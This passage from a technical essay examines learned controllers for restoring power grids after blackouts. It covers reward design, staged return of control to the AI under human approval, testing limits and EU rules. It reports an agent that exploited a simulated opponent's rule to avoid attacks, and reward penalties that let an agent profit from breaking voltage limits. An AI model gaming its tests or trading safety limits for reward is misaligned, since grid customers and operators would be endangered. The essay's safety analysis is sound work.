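Solar panels can hide demand in a similar way. Suppose another feeder's meter normally shows 10 MW at noon because rooftop panels supply 6 MW of the 16 MW its customers use. After power returns, the panels' inverters typically wait a few minutes to reconnect. The island therefore has to supply the full 16 MW at first, and its load from the feeder drops to 10 MW when the panels start up.

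The formula also shows why the French connection was valuable. The largest safe step grows with the square root of Ec, so doubling both the stored energy and the speed of response doubles the step. An alternating-current link lets an island share the neighbouring grid's generators. NESO notes that this allowed Spain and Portugal to restore demand in larger blocks. Britain's links to the continent use direct current, which can deliver power but gives less help with frequency and voltage.

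### Learned methods for restoration

Planners can build this frequency limit into the restoration plan, as *Frequency Nadir-Constrained Power System Restoration Planning with Energy Storage* (2026) does. Learned methods are instead designed to choose each step as conditions change.

*Power Distribution System Blackstart Restoration Using Renewable Energy* (2025), a review, describes how reinforcement learning could do this on local networks. An agent could train on past hurricane weather, for example, and learn how to use local generators and batteries in a black start. The review says that an accurate model of a real network is hard to derive, and presents "model-free" methods, which learn by trial and error without an explicit model, as a robust alternative.

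That advantage seems smaller than it sounds, because the agent has to learn mostly in a simulator, which is itself a model. No utility will black out a town thousands of times to train an agent. If the simulated feeders always draw 10 MW when reconnected, the agent will learn to connect them whole.

The design of the reward matters as well. *Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Proximal Policy Optimization for Power Distribution System Restoration* (2025) trains several agents with the reward

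r = αΔP − β(P_loss / P_gen) − λξ

ΔP is the load restored in this step, with extra weight for important customers. P_loss is the power lost in the network, P_gen is the available generation, and ξ measures how far the step pushes the network outside its limits. The weights α, β and λ set how much each term counts.

Breaking a limit only subtracts points, so a large enough gain can make up for it. Suppose α gives one point per 100 kW restored and losses are negligible. An agent can restore 300 kW safely, or restore 500 kW and let the voltage fall 0.02 below its limit. The safe step scores 3 points. The unsafe step scores 5 − 1 = 4 if λ is 50, but only 5 − 4 = 1 if λ is 200. The penalty therefore enforces the limit only if the designers chose a high enough λ, so a separate filter that rejects unsafe steps would be a sensible addition.

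Calculating the reward also requires measurements of the power restored to every load, the losses and the size of every violation. A simulator provides all of these. A real controller does not need the reward after training, but if its inputs must be equally complete, it will not work reliably where telemetry has failed. It also needs switches that respond to remote commands, which some Spanish substations did not have that day.

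The study also covers a small network, with generation capped at 2,400 kW. Spain lost 25,638 MW of demand, more than 10,000 times as much. A local network is a reasonable place to start, and many small islands could one day help restore a large grid. But success at this scale is little evidence that a learned controller could join eight islands across a country.

### Who lets the controller back in

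There seems to be no agreed standard for returning control to a learned model after a blackout, but existing practice suggests who should decide. Spanish distribution companies needed the transmission operator's permission to reconnect customers, because only the operator could judge how much load an island could take. For the same reason, a learned controller in the example town should need two approvals to resume control, and it should not be able to give either one itself. The transmission operator should approve because it knows whether the wider grid is stable, and the town's grid company should approve because it knows whether its sensors and switches work.

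Authority also has to be clear because each island needs one frequency master, the plant or operator responsible for holding its frequency. If the town's battery controller also corrects the frequency, the two may work against each other.

At least three conditions should hold before the controller gets any authority back:

- Complete measurements. Every important input is live and correctly timed, and the readings agree with one another. In the town, the line flows and local generation should add up to demand.
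- A familiar layout. The town is connected to the main grid, and its breakers are in an arrangement that the controller met in training.
- Accurate forecasts. Errors have stayed within their usual range for a set period.

The share of customers with power would be a poor measure of when the learned controller can return. By that measure, Spain was ready at 07:00 on 29 April, but five hours later solar output was half its forecast.

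The length of the forecast check matters, because a faulty model can pass a short one by luck. Suppose a model is still badly wrong in one hour out of ten. With n independent checks, the chance that it passes all of them is

P = 0.9ⁿ

The model would have an 8 percent chance of passing 24 independent checks. But errors in neighbouring hours tend to be alike, so a day of hourly checks may be worth only about six independent ones. In that case, the model has a 53 percent chance of passing a one-day check and about a 1 percent chance of passing a one-week check, which also covers a weekend.

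Waiting costs little if the controller's job is to save money. At savings of €1,000 a day, a week's delay costs the town €7,000. If a second blackout would cost €5 million, the delay only has to lower the chance of one by 0.14 percentage points to be worth the money. A delay is harder to justify for an emergency controller that sheds load better than relays do, because it may be most useful while the grid is still weak. That controller still needs good measurements, but the company might accept a shorter wait.

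### Authority in stages

Spain brought back its conventional automation and its markets gradually. The shared system that automatically balances the peninsula's generation restarted at 00:06, more than 11 hours after the collapse, and participants were still joining it at 09:18. Operators lifted a limit on renewable generation at 07:03. They ended the state of emergency at 14:36, and the market resumed with the schedule for 30 April. Red Eléctrica still kept stricter security standards afterward than before the blackout.

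A learned controller could return in a similar way. The periods below are only illustrative.

| Stage | What the controller may do in the town | Before the next stage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shadow | Record the settings it would choose, without sending them | A week of complete data and normal forecast errors |
| Advice | Recommend settings that an operator approves or rejects | Three days in which operators reject nothing as unsafe |
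| Limited control | Adjust the gas plant by up to 5 MW and keep imports below 80 MW | A week without a safety filter blocking an action |
| Full control | Optimise within the N-1 rule | Not applicable |

Each stage gives evidence that the earlier ones can't. Shadow operation shows whether the controller's choices look sensible, but not how the grid responds to them. Limited control tests that response while keeping any mistake small. In the town, the connected grid could easily absorb a 5 MW error at the gas plant.

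The controller should move up one stage at a time but be able to drop straight to the lowest stage, which is another use of hysteresis. If 40 towns have similar controllers, the companies running them should stagger the returns, since a shared fault could otherwise affect every town on the same day.

The drawback is that people have to run the grid by hand for longer, when they are already tired. The company can reduce this work by bringing back simple automation first, as Spain did.

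### The case for using learned tools sooner

Some would say that this caution keeps the tools away when they could help most. Power can be restored in a huge number of possible sequences, and delay is expensive. If each lost megawatt-hour costs €3,000, restoring all of Spain's demand one hour earlier would save about €77 million. Restoration also suits an advisory tool better than a sudden collapse does, because operators often have minutes between steps to check each suggestion.

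This is a strong argument for advice, and a learned tool might be particularly good at predicting cold load. Utilities routinely reconnect feeders after local faults, so they could train a model on how long each outage lasted, how cold it was and how much power the feeder drew when it returned. For the 10 MW feeder, such a model might predict 19 MW where an ordinary forecast predicts 10. It would be less reliable after a blackout longer than any outage in its data, so operators should still leave a margin.

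It is less clear how much time better advice would have saved in Spain. Much of the delay came from plants that could not run stably, substations that staff had to visit and people who could not reach one another by phone. Even an excellent plan does not fix these problems, though a tool could help operators find another route when a plant fails.

Faster steps can also cost more time than they save. If a tool saves s minutes per step but raises the chance of collapsing the island by p, and a collapse costs C minutes, the tool helps only if

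s > pC

When a tool saves 2 minutes per step and a collapse loses three hours, the tool speeds up restoration only if it raises the risk of collapse by less than about 1.1 percentage points per step. A tool that misjudges one cold feeder in 50, and collapses the island each time, would make restoration slower.

The joint exercises that ENTSO-E's panel recommends would be a good way to measure this. Crews would restore a simulated grid from a blackout, some with a learned adviser and some with the simple rule that feeders return at double their normal load. In half the runs, all measurements would work. In the rest, telemetry would fail, a black-start plant would not start, and solar panels would reconnect without warning. Researchers would compare the two methods by how much energy customers went without and how many islands collapsed.

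The simulator used in the exercises may get the cold load wrong, so it needs to be checked. The real black-start tests that the panel wants might not reveal such an error, because they could use pumps or batteries as demand, and these don't behave like cold homes. Utilities should therefore also have the tool predict the load before every ordinary feeder reconnection, then record the actual load. A company with 200 long feeder outages a year would soon know how often the tool's errors were large enough to endanger an island.

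If crews with the adviser restore power sooner in both kinds of run, without more collapses, operators should have access to it from the first hour of a blackout. If it helps only when every measurement works, they should not have access to it until all the measurements are back.

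## Whether behaviour can be tested for events that have hardly ever happened

Drills and simulator runs can show how a controller, its operators and its fallback cope with the events their designers chose to include. How much this shows about the next superstorm or blackout depends on how many events the tests covered and how closely they resembled real ones.

### The 3/n limit

Suppose a controller gets through n independent extreme events without failing. If it fails in a share p of such events, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper bound on p is the value that would still produce a clean record 5 percent of the time:

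(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

To show with 95 percent confidence that the controller fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 extreme events, engineers need about 3,000 events without a failure. At one such event a decade, that would take 30,000 years. If the controller fails once during the test, they need about 4,700 events in total.

Some published results look weaker in this light. Dogoulis and Cordy (2026), in *Risk Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control*, trained an agent that kept a small simulated grid running in all five of its test weeks. It could still fail in up to 45 percent of such weeks. Malik's two-layer controller survived all 20 of its line-outage runs, which leaves a failure rate of up to 14 percent. (With so few trials, the exact bound is a little lower than 3/n.)

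Only simulation can provide thousands of trials, but a clean record there limits the failure rate only inside the simulator. If m is the share of real events in which the controller would fail although the simulator shows it succeeding, then

real failure rate ≤ simulated failure rate + m

If a controller gets through 3,000 simulated storms without failing, its failure rate in the simulator is probably at most 0.1 percent. But if the simulator wrongly shows it coping with one storm in 50, its real failure rate could be as high as 2.1 percent, and a million more clean runs would lower that limit only to about 2 percent. After the first few hundred runs, engineers would probably learn more by checking the simulator than by running more tests on it.

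The runs also have to be independent. A thousand variations on one hurricane share its track and most of its physics, so they provide far less evidence than a thousand separate storms would.

### From replay to live drills

Engineers can replay measurements from a past event, such as the voltages in Spain on 28 April 2025, to see when a monitor would have raised an alarm and what the controller would have proposed first. But the recording reflects what the operators actually did, so once the controller acts differently, engineers need a simulator to work out what would have happened next. They also know how the event ended, and may have tuned the controller to it without meaning to.

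History contains too few extreme events for testing, so engineers can create synthetic ones. They can raise demand above the record, move a storm, or combine a cold snap with a failed gas plant. These tests can show that a controller breaks down in conditions its designers imagined, but like adversarial training, they cover only what the simulator contains.

A simulated opponent that cuts lines or corrupts readings finds failures in fewer runs than random testing does. It can't measure how often those failures would occur, because it targets the most harmful line, which a storm would hit only by chance. If it finds no failures, the controller may be robust, or the opponent may be too weak to find them.

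In a hardware-in-the-loop test, the real control computer, relays and communication equipment exchange signals with a simulated grid running in real time. This can expose late messages, frozen readings and faults that appear only after a restart, such as the wrong date from Telstra's GPS card. But the grid's physics are still simulated, and running in real time makes the tests slow. One test bench would need 125 days of continuous running to test 3,000 one-hour events.

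Engineers can also run the controller beside the operators without letting it act, as in the shadow stage after a blackout. This is the best way to count false alarms, because the data come from the real grid and include its gaps and errors. But a quiet year contains hardly any extreme hours, so it provides little test of how the controller behaves in them.

Live drills are the only tests that include real equipment and real people together. A company can hand control of the gas plant back to an operator without warning on an ordinary afternoon, or disconnect the example town from the grid for an hour to see whether it can power itself. But nobody will hold these drills during a storm, and companies can hold only a few. Even for the mild conditions of the drills, ten successes in ten attempts would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 26 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

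### What agents score on Grid2Op

Most published evidence on learned control of transmission grids comes from simulated opponents and synthetic weeks of grid operation, usually in RTE's free simulator, Grid2Op. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025) explains that RTE began its competitions in 2019 to encourage this research.

The 2026 competition kept the five-minute steps and the 15-minute limit on overloads from 2021. A line also disconnects immediately if its load exceeds twice its load limit. The run ends when the flow calculation has no solution.

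Researchers can test an agent in unfamiliar conditions by using weeks kept out of training, adding an opponent, or moving the agent to another grid. Held-out weeks are the mildest test because they come from the same collection as the training weeks.

*Learning to Run Power Networks* (Zetto, Schäfer and Huang, 2026) tested an agent that looks ahead through sequences of switching actions, as the program AlphaZero does with moves in board games. The table compares this agent with those tested by Dogoulis and Cordy, including LJN, which is based on a 2023 competition winner.

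| Simulated grid | Agent | Share of steps survived |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14 nodes | Doing nothing | 10.5% |
| 14 nodes | AlphaZero-style search | 98.4% |
| 14 nodes | Dogoulis and Cordy | 100% |
| 36 nodes, with maintenance outages | Dogoulis and Cordy | 88% |
| 118 nodes, with maintenance and an opponent | Dogoulis and Cordy | 22% |
| 118 nodes, with maintenance and an opponent | LJN, switching actions only | 36% |

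The 98.4 percent slightly overstates typical performance, since it averages the best result from each of four training runs. Still, these agents have nearly solved the smallest grid, but they fail most of the time on the larger one with an opponent. Dogoulis and Cordy allowed their agent only one switching action per step, although the rules permit several, and this restriction may explain part of the gap.

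Zetto and colleagues also found that an agent given only the line loadings learned faster and slightly better than agents given fuller data, including voltages. This suggests that an agent can do very well on this benchmark without using voltage data, so a high score is little evidence of how it would act in a high-voltage cascade like Spain's.

### An opponent that the controller could avoid

The controller in *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* did much better on a 118-node grid in the 2026 AI4REALNET competition, completing 189 of the 208 final test weeks. It could use power plants and storage as well as switching. It decides using optimisation and short simulations, because the learned components its developers tried brought no detectable benefit.

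The controller also exploited a rule of the simulated opponent. The opponent could cut 22 lines across three regions, but it cancelled an attack if one of these lines was already out of service in the region. The controller therefore kept one line per region switched off. In 764 local test weeks, it faced 62 attacks, compared with 2,378 when the developers disabled this tactic. In a storm, switching off a line in advance would not protect the others, and it would leave the grid with fewer spares.

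Avoiding the attacks made a fairly small difference. The full controller completed 706 of the 764 weeks, and the version without the trick for avoiding attacks completed 679, despite facing about three a week. A controller that did nothing completed 152.

The comparison between agents is still unfair because their actions affect how often the opponent attacks. An agent that only reconnected lines faced 3,513 attacks and completed just 92 weeks, since each reconnection could open a region to attack again. The do-nothing agent faced 1,226 attacks. A better test of robustness would cut the same lines at the same times for every agent.

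Even without the trick, this opponent is mild compared with a severe storm. On average, it tries to attack a line in each region about every 32 hours and keeps that line out for two hours. If every attempt succeeded and the regions were independent, all three regions would have a line out at the same time for only about two and a half minutes a week. The opponent never keeps two lines out at once in the same region.

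Reusing a test can also weaken it. The developers ran 33 evaluations of 14 versions on the same 208 validation weeks and used the results to choose which parts to keep. The final controller scored 72.9 on those weeks and 64.4 on the sealed final set, although it completed slightly more of the final weeks. The developers have not found the cause of the lower score. Selecting among versions tends to inflate the score on the test used to select them, so a grid company should keep some of its test events sealed until the final evaluation.

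Other researchers report tests on unfamiliar grids because such tests are on the AI4PowerGrids checklist. An author can meet this item by testing on one network layout, generation mix or operating regime absent from training. *Toward Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Neural AC Power Flow* (2026) tested power-flow prediction models on a 500-node grid after they had been trained on grids of 30 to 118 nodes. Training on several grids did not close the gap in accuracy between familiar and unfamiliar grids.

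*FLARE* (2026) tested language models that restore power on a local feeder using incomplete data. Changes in layout, load and small-scale generation had no consistent effect, which the paper rightly does not treat as proof of robustness. A separate guard rejected 15,706 proposals, of which 15,142 would have been unsafe. No unsafe action reached the simulated feeder, so testing the models without their guard would have produced very different results.

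### Robustness and resilience

A benchmark score also doesn't show how a controller behaves when its readings are wrong. Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025), in *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, proposed ways to measure this. They altered only the agent's observations of the simulated grid, not the grid itself, and compared each run with an undisturbed one.

They define robustness as keeping up performance under disturbance. Their measures include:

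lost reward = Σ Rᵤ − Σ Rₚ

changed actions = number of steps in which aₚ ≠ aᵤ

where R is the reward at each step, a is the action, and the subscripts mean undisturbed (u) and perturbed (p). They also count the steps before the grid fails.

Resilience is the ability to recover. If the disturbance starts at t₀, the reward is lowest at t_min, and its highest point after that is at t_max, then

degradation time = t_min − t₀

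recovery time = t_max − t_min

In one run, the reward began to fall at about step 2,800, reached its lowest point at step 2,990 and peaked at step 3,100. The decline lasted about 190 steps, or nearly 16 hours at five minutes a step, and the recovery took 110 steps, or about 9 hours.

Tjhay and colleagues tested an existing learned agent on the 14-node grid in 35 runs. They used three kinds of disturbance: random faults that zeroed or distorted single readings, changes of up to 10 percent designed to make the agent's best action look unattractive, and an attacker trained to choose when and how to interfere.

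| Disturbance | Survival compared with undisturbed runs | Actions changed per 1,000 steps | Recovery time, reward | Recovery time, grid state |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random faults, a new one in 20% of steps | About 95% | 6 | 527 steps | 331 steps |
| Small targeted changes | Above 90% | 2 | 467 steps | 452 steps |
| Trained attacker | Below 30% | 53 | 518 steps | 1,057 steps |

A company that tested only random faults would have thought this agent robust. But testing with the trained attacker may make the agent look more fragile than it would be in a storm, which is unlikely to corrupt exactly the readings that matter most.

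The time the reward takes to recover differs little between the attacker that usually brought down the grid early and the faults that did little harm. Measuring how the grid's state recovers distinguishes them better, but neither measure can account for runs that end before the grid recovers. Any assessment should therefore start with whether the grid survived.

The definition of recovery can also count a partial recovery as complete. Suppose the reward falls from 10 to 2, climbs to 5 within an hour and stays there. The formula gives a recovery time of one hour, although the reward is still only half its original level. Tjhay and colleagues also report the highest reward after the low point, which would show the shortfall. A grid company could instead measure the time until the reward returns to within, say, 5 percent of its undisturbed level.

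The measures don't yet have thresholds for deciding when an agent is good enough. Tjhay and colleagues leave it to future work to agree on these with decision-makers and use them for certification.

### Why the parts need a joint test

An agent's test score, however good, covers only one part of the design. In an extreme event, a monitor has to detect the problem, control has to pass to a person or a fallback, and that person or fallback has to save the grid. The system as a whole can fail even if each part passes its own test.

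Take the storm in which the load on one of the town's lines rises by 6 percentage points a minute and the fallback needs 5 minutes to stop the rise. The monitor passes its test by raising the alarm within a minute of the line reaching 70 percent. The transfer passes because the gas plant starts obeying the fallback within two minutes. The fallback passes because it limits the peak to 100 percent when it starts at 70. In a real storm, the delays add up:

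peak = 70 + 6 × (1 + 2 + 5) = 118 percent

Joint tests can also catch a fault that moves from one part to the next. In Ohio in 2003, FirstEnergy's alarm program transferred to its backup computer but was still stalled there, so a test of the transfer alone could have recorded a success.

### A test plan for the town's controller

The town's company could test its controller, monitor, handback and fallback as one system. It would run every simulated event twice, once with the whole system and once with the fallback in charge from the start. An event would count as a failure if the whole system cut off at least 5 MW more customer load than the fallback alone. This would test whether adding the learned controller makes the town less safe.

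| Test | Amount | Condition for passing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Replay | All recorded events available from similar grids | The alarm leaves the fallback enough time in every event it is designed to handle |
| Synthetic extremes | 3,000 independent events | No failures |
| Opponent | 500 fixed attacks on lines, sensors and data links | Engineers correct every failure or add it to the controller's written limits |
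| Hardware in the loop | 300 one-hour events with late data, frozen readings and restarts | No failures |
| Beside the operators | One year | At most two false handbacks a month |
| Live drills | Ten, half of them unannounced | An operator or the default action takes over in time in every drill |

The numbers of tests are illustrative, but they follow from the 3/n bound. Zero failures in the synthetic events would put the simulated failure rate below 0.1 percent, and zero failures on the test bench would put the failure rate there below 1 percent. The bench tests would take 12.5 days of continuous running, so their cost should be manageable.

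If the system fails, engineers should correct it and test it again on new events, because rerunning the old ones would mostly show that they had fixed the cases they already knew about. The synthetic events should include some that exceed the fallback's own limits, since a system can match its fallback perfectly and still black out the town. The company should report those losses separately.

During the controller's year beside the operators, engineers should also compare the simulator's prediction with the real grid after every ordinary line trip. If the simulator is badly wrong in 3 of 100 cases, a claim of 1 failure in 1,000 is not credible. Good agreement would be weaker evidence that the simulator is right about storms, since ordinary trips don't saturate transformers or break the grid into islands.

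A utility could reasonably object that its existing relays and operators were never tested this much. Comparing the new system with the fallback partly addresses this objection, because the new system then only has to be no worse than what the town would otherwise use.

### What the rules require

Some companies in the EU will have to do part of this by law. *Article 15* of the EU's AI Act (official text on the AI Act Service Desk) requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults in the system or its surroundings. It allows backup or fail-safe plans as a way to achieve robustness but does not require them. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in these provisions.

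The Act's Article 9 requires developers to test high-risk systems against measures and probability thresholds they set in advance, but it doesn't say how low the failure rate has to be. Article 14 requires human oversight, including a way to interrupt the system so that it stops in a safe state. Stopping a grid controller isn't safe unless something else takes over, so this duty seems hard to meet without a working fallback.

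An EU amendment has postponed these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those in critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) lists August 2028 as the date for AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

The duties may not apply to many systems anyway. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, explains that systems already in use before December 2027 are exempt unless their design changes significantly, though public authorities must make theirs comply by August 2030. For a learned controller, the exemption could depend on whether regular retraining counts as a significant change.

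The European Commission's draft guidelines also define the high-risk category narrowly. The operator must be a designated critical entity, and the AI must be a safety component that directly protects the infrastructure. Software that only improves cost or efficiency doesn't qualify. The Commission's examples, in AI Act Service Desk's *Critical Infrastructure*, place these systems on either side of the line:

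| High-risk | Not high-risk |
| --- | --- |
| Anomaly detection that supports decisions on grid stability or shutdowns | Anomaly detection that gives operators something further to check |
| Fire-alarm control in a cloud computing centre | Prediction of the load on a telecom network |
| Traffic-light control based on live monitoring | Forecasts of electricity demand |

The two kinds of anomaly detection are hard to tell apart. The law firm Cuatrecasas notes that a system can be high-risk even with a person in the loop. The guidelines also exclude forecasts of grid imbalances. The Commission accepts that a bad forecast could affect grid stability, but sees no direct link to harm. That view seems too narrow when the forecast feeds the controller, its safety filter and its fallback. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI general principles* (2026) makes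 clear that the guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say.

To reach safety integrity level 2 under IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, a protective function that operates only occasionally must fail fewer than 1 in 100 times it is needed. For level 3, the limit is 1 in 1,000. Showing this by testing alone would take about 300 trials without a failure for level 2 and 3,000 for level 3. Engineers usually rely instead on known failure rates for components and on logic simple enough to analyse, but a large neural network offers little of either.

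AI standards have not filled this gap. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on AI and functional safety, gives guidance but sets no requirements. Tjhay and colleagues point out that ISO/IEC 24029-2, on the robustness of neural networks, mainly suits tasks such as classification and doesn't provide performance measures. In the United States, the guidance from CISA and its partners is voluntary.

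### Certifying the limits instead of the model

Some engineers would conclude that nobody can certify a learned controller for extreme events. The 3/n bound assumes that test events come from the same range as future ones, and nobody knows that range for superstorms or national blackouts. A certificate based on 3,000 synthetic storms would cover only the kinds of storm that the simulator's designers thought of.

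This is a convincing argument against certifying a controller that is allowed to take any action. It is weaker against a controller with a narrow role, because engineers can then certify the limits on its actions. Suppose the town draws 110 MW, importing 80 MW and getting 30 MW from its gas plant. A separate limiter lets the learned controller change the plant's output by at most 5 MW. At worst, the controller would cut the plant's output by 5 MW and raise imports to 85 MW, well below the N-1 limit of 100 MW. Engineers can establish this with simple arithmetic, however strange the conditions and whatever the neural network outputs.

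The guarantee depends on the limiter working and on demand staying within the remaining 15 MW of headroom. If demand exceeds that, the fallback has to act. The limiter and the fallback are both simple enough to analyse and test by established methods, though a storm can still exceed the conditions they were built for.

Limiting an emergency controller's actions can stop it from cutting off too many customers, but can't make it cut off enough. That requires an independent relay that disconnects customers if the voltage has not recovered after, say, three seconds. Engineers could certify the relay if they can show that it works from any state the learned controller might leave the grid in. The controller would have those three seconds to find a better solution than the relay's.

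Restoring a country's power after a blackout is much harder to limit in this way. A controller allowed to reconnect only one small feeder at a time is easy to check but not very useful, while one allowed to join whole islands of the grid can cause a second collapse with a single command.
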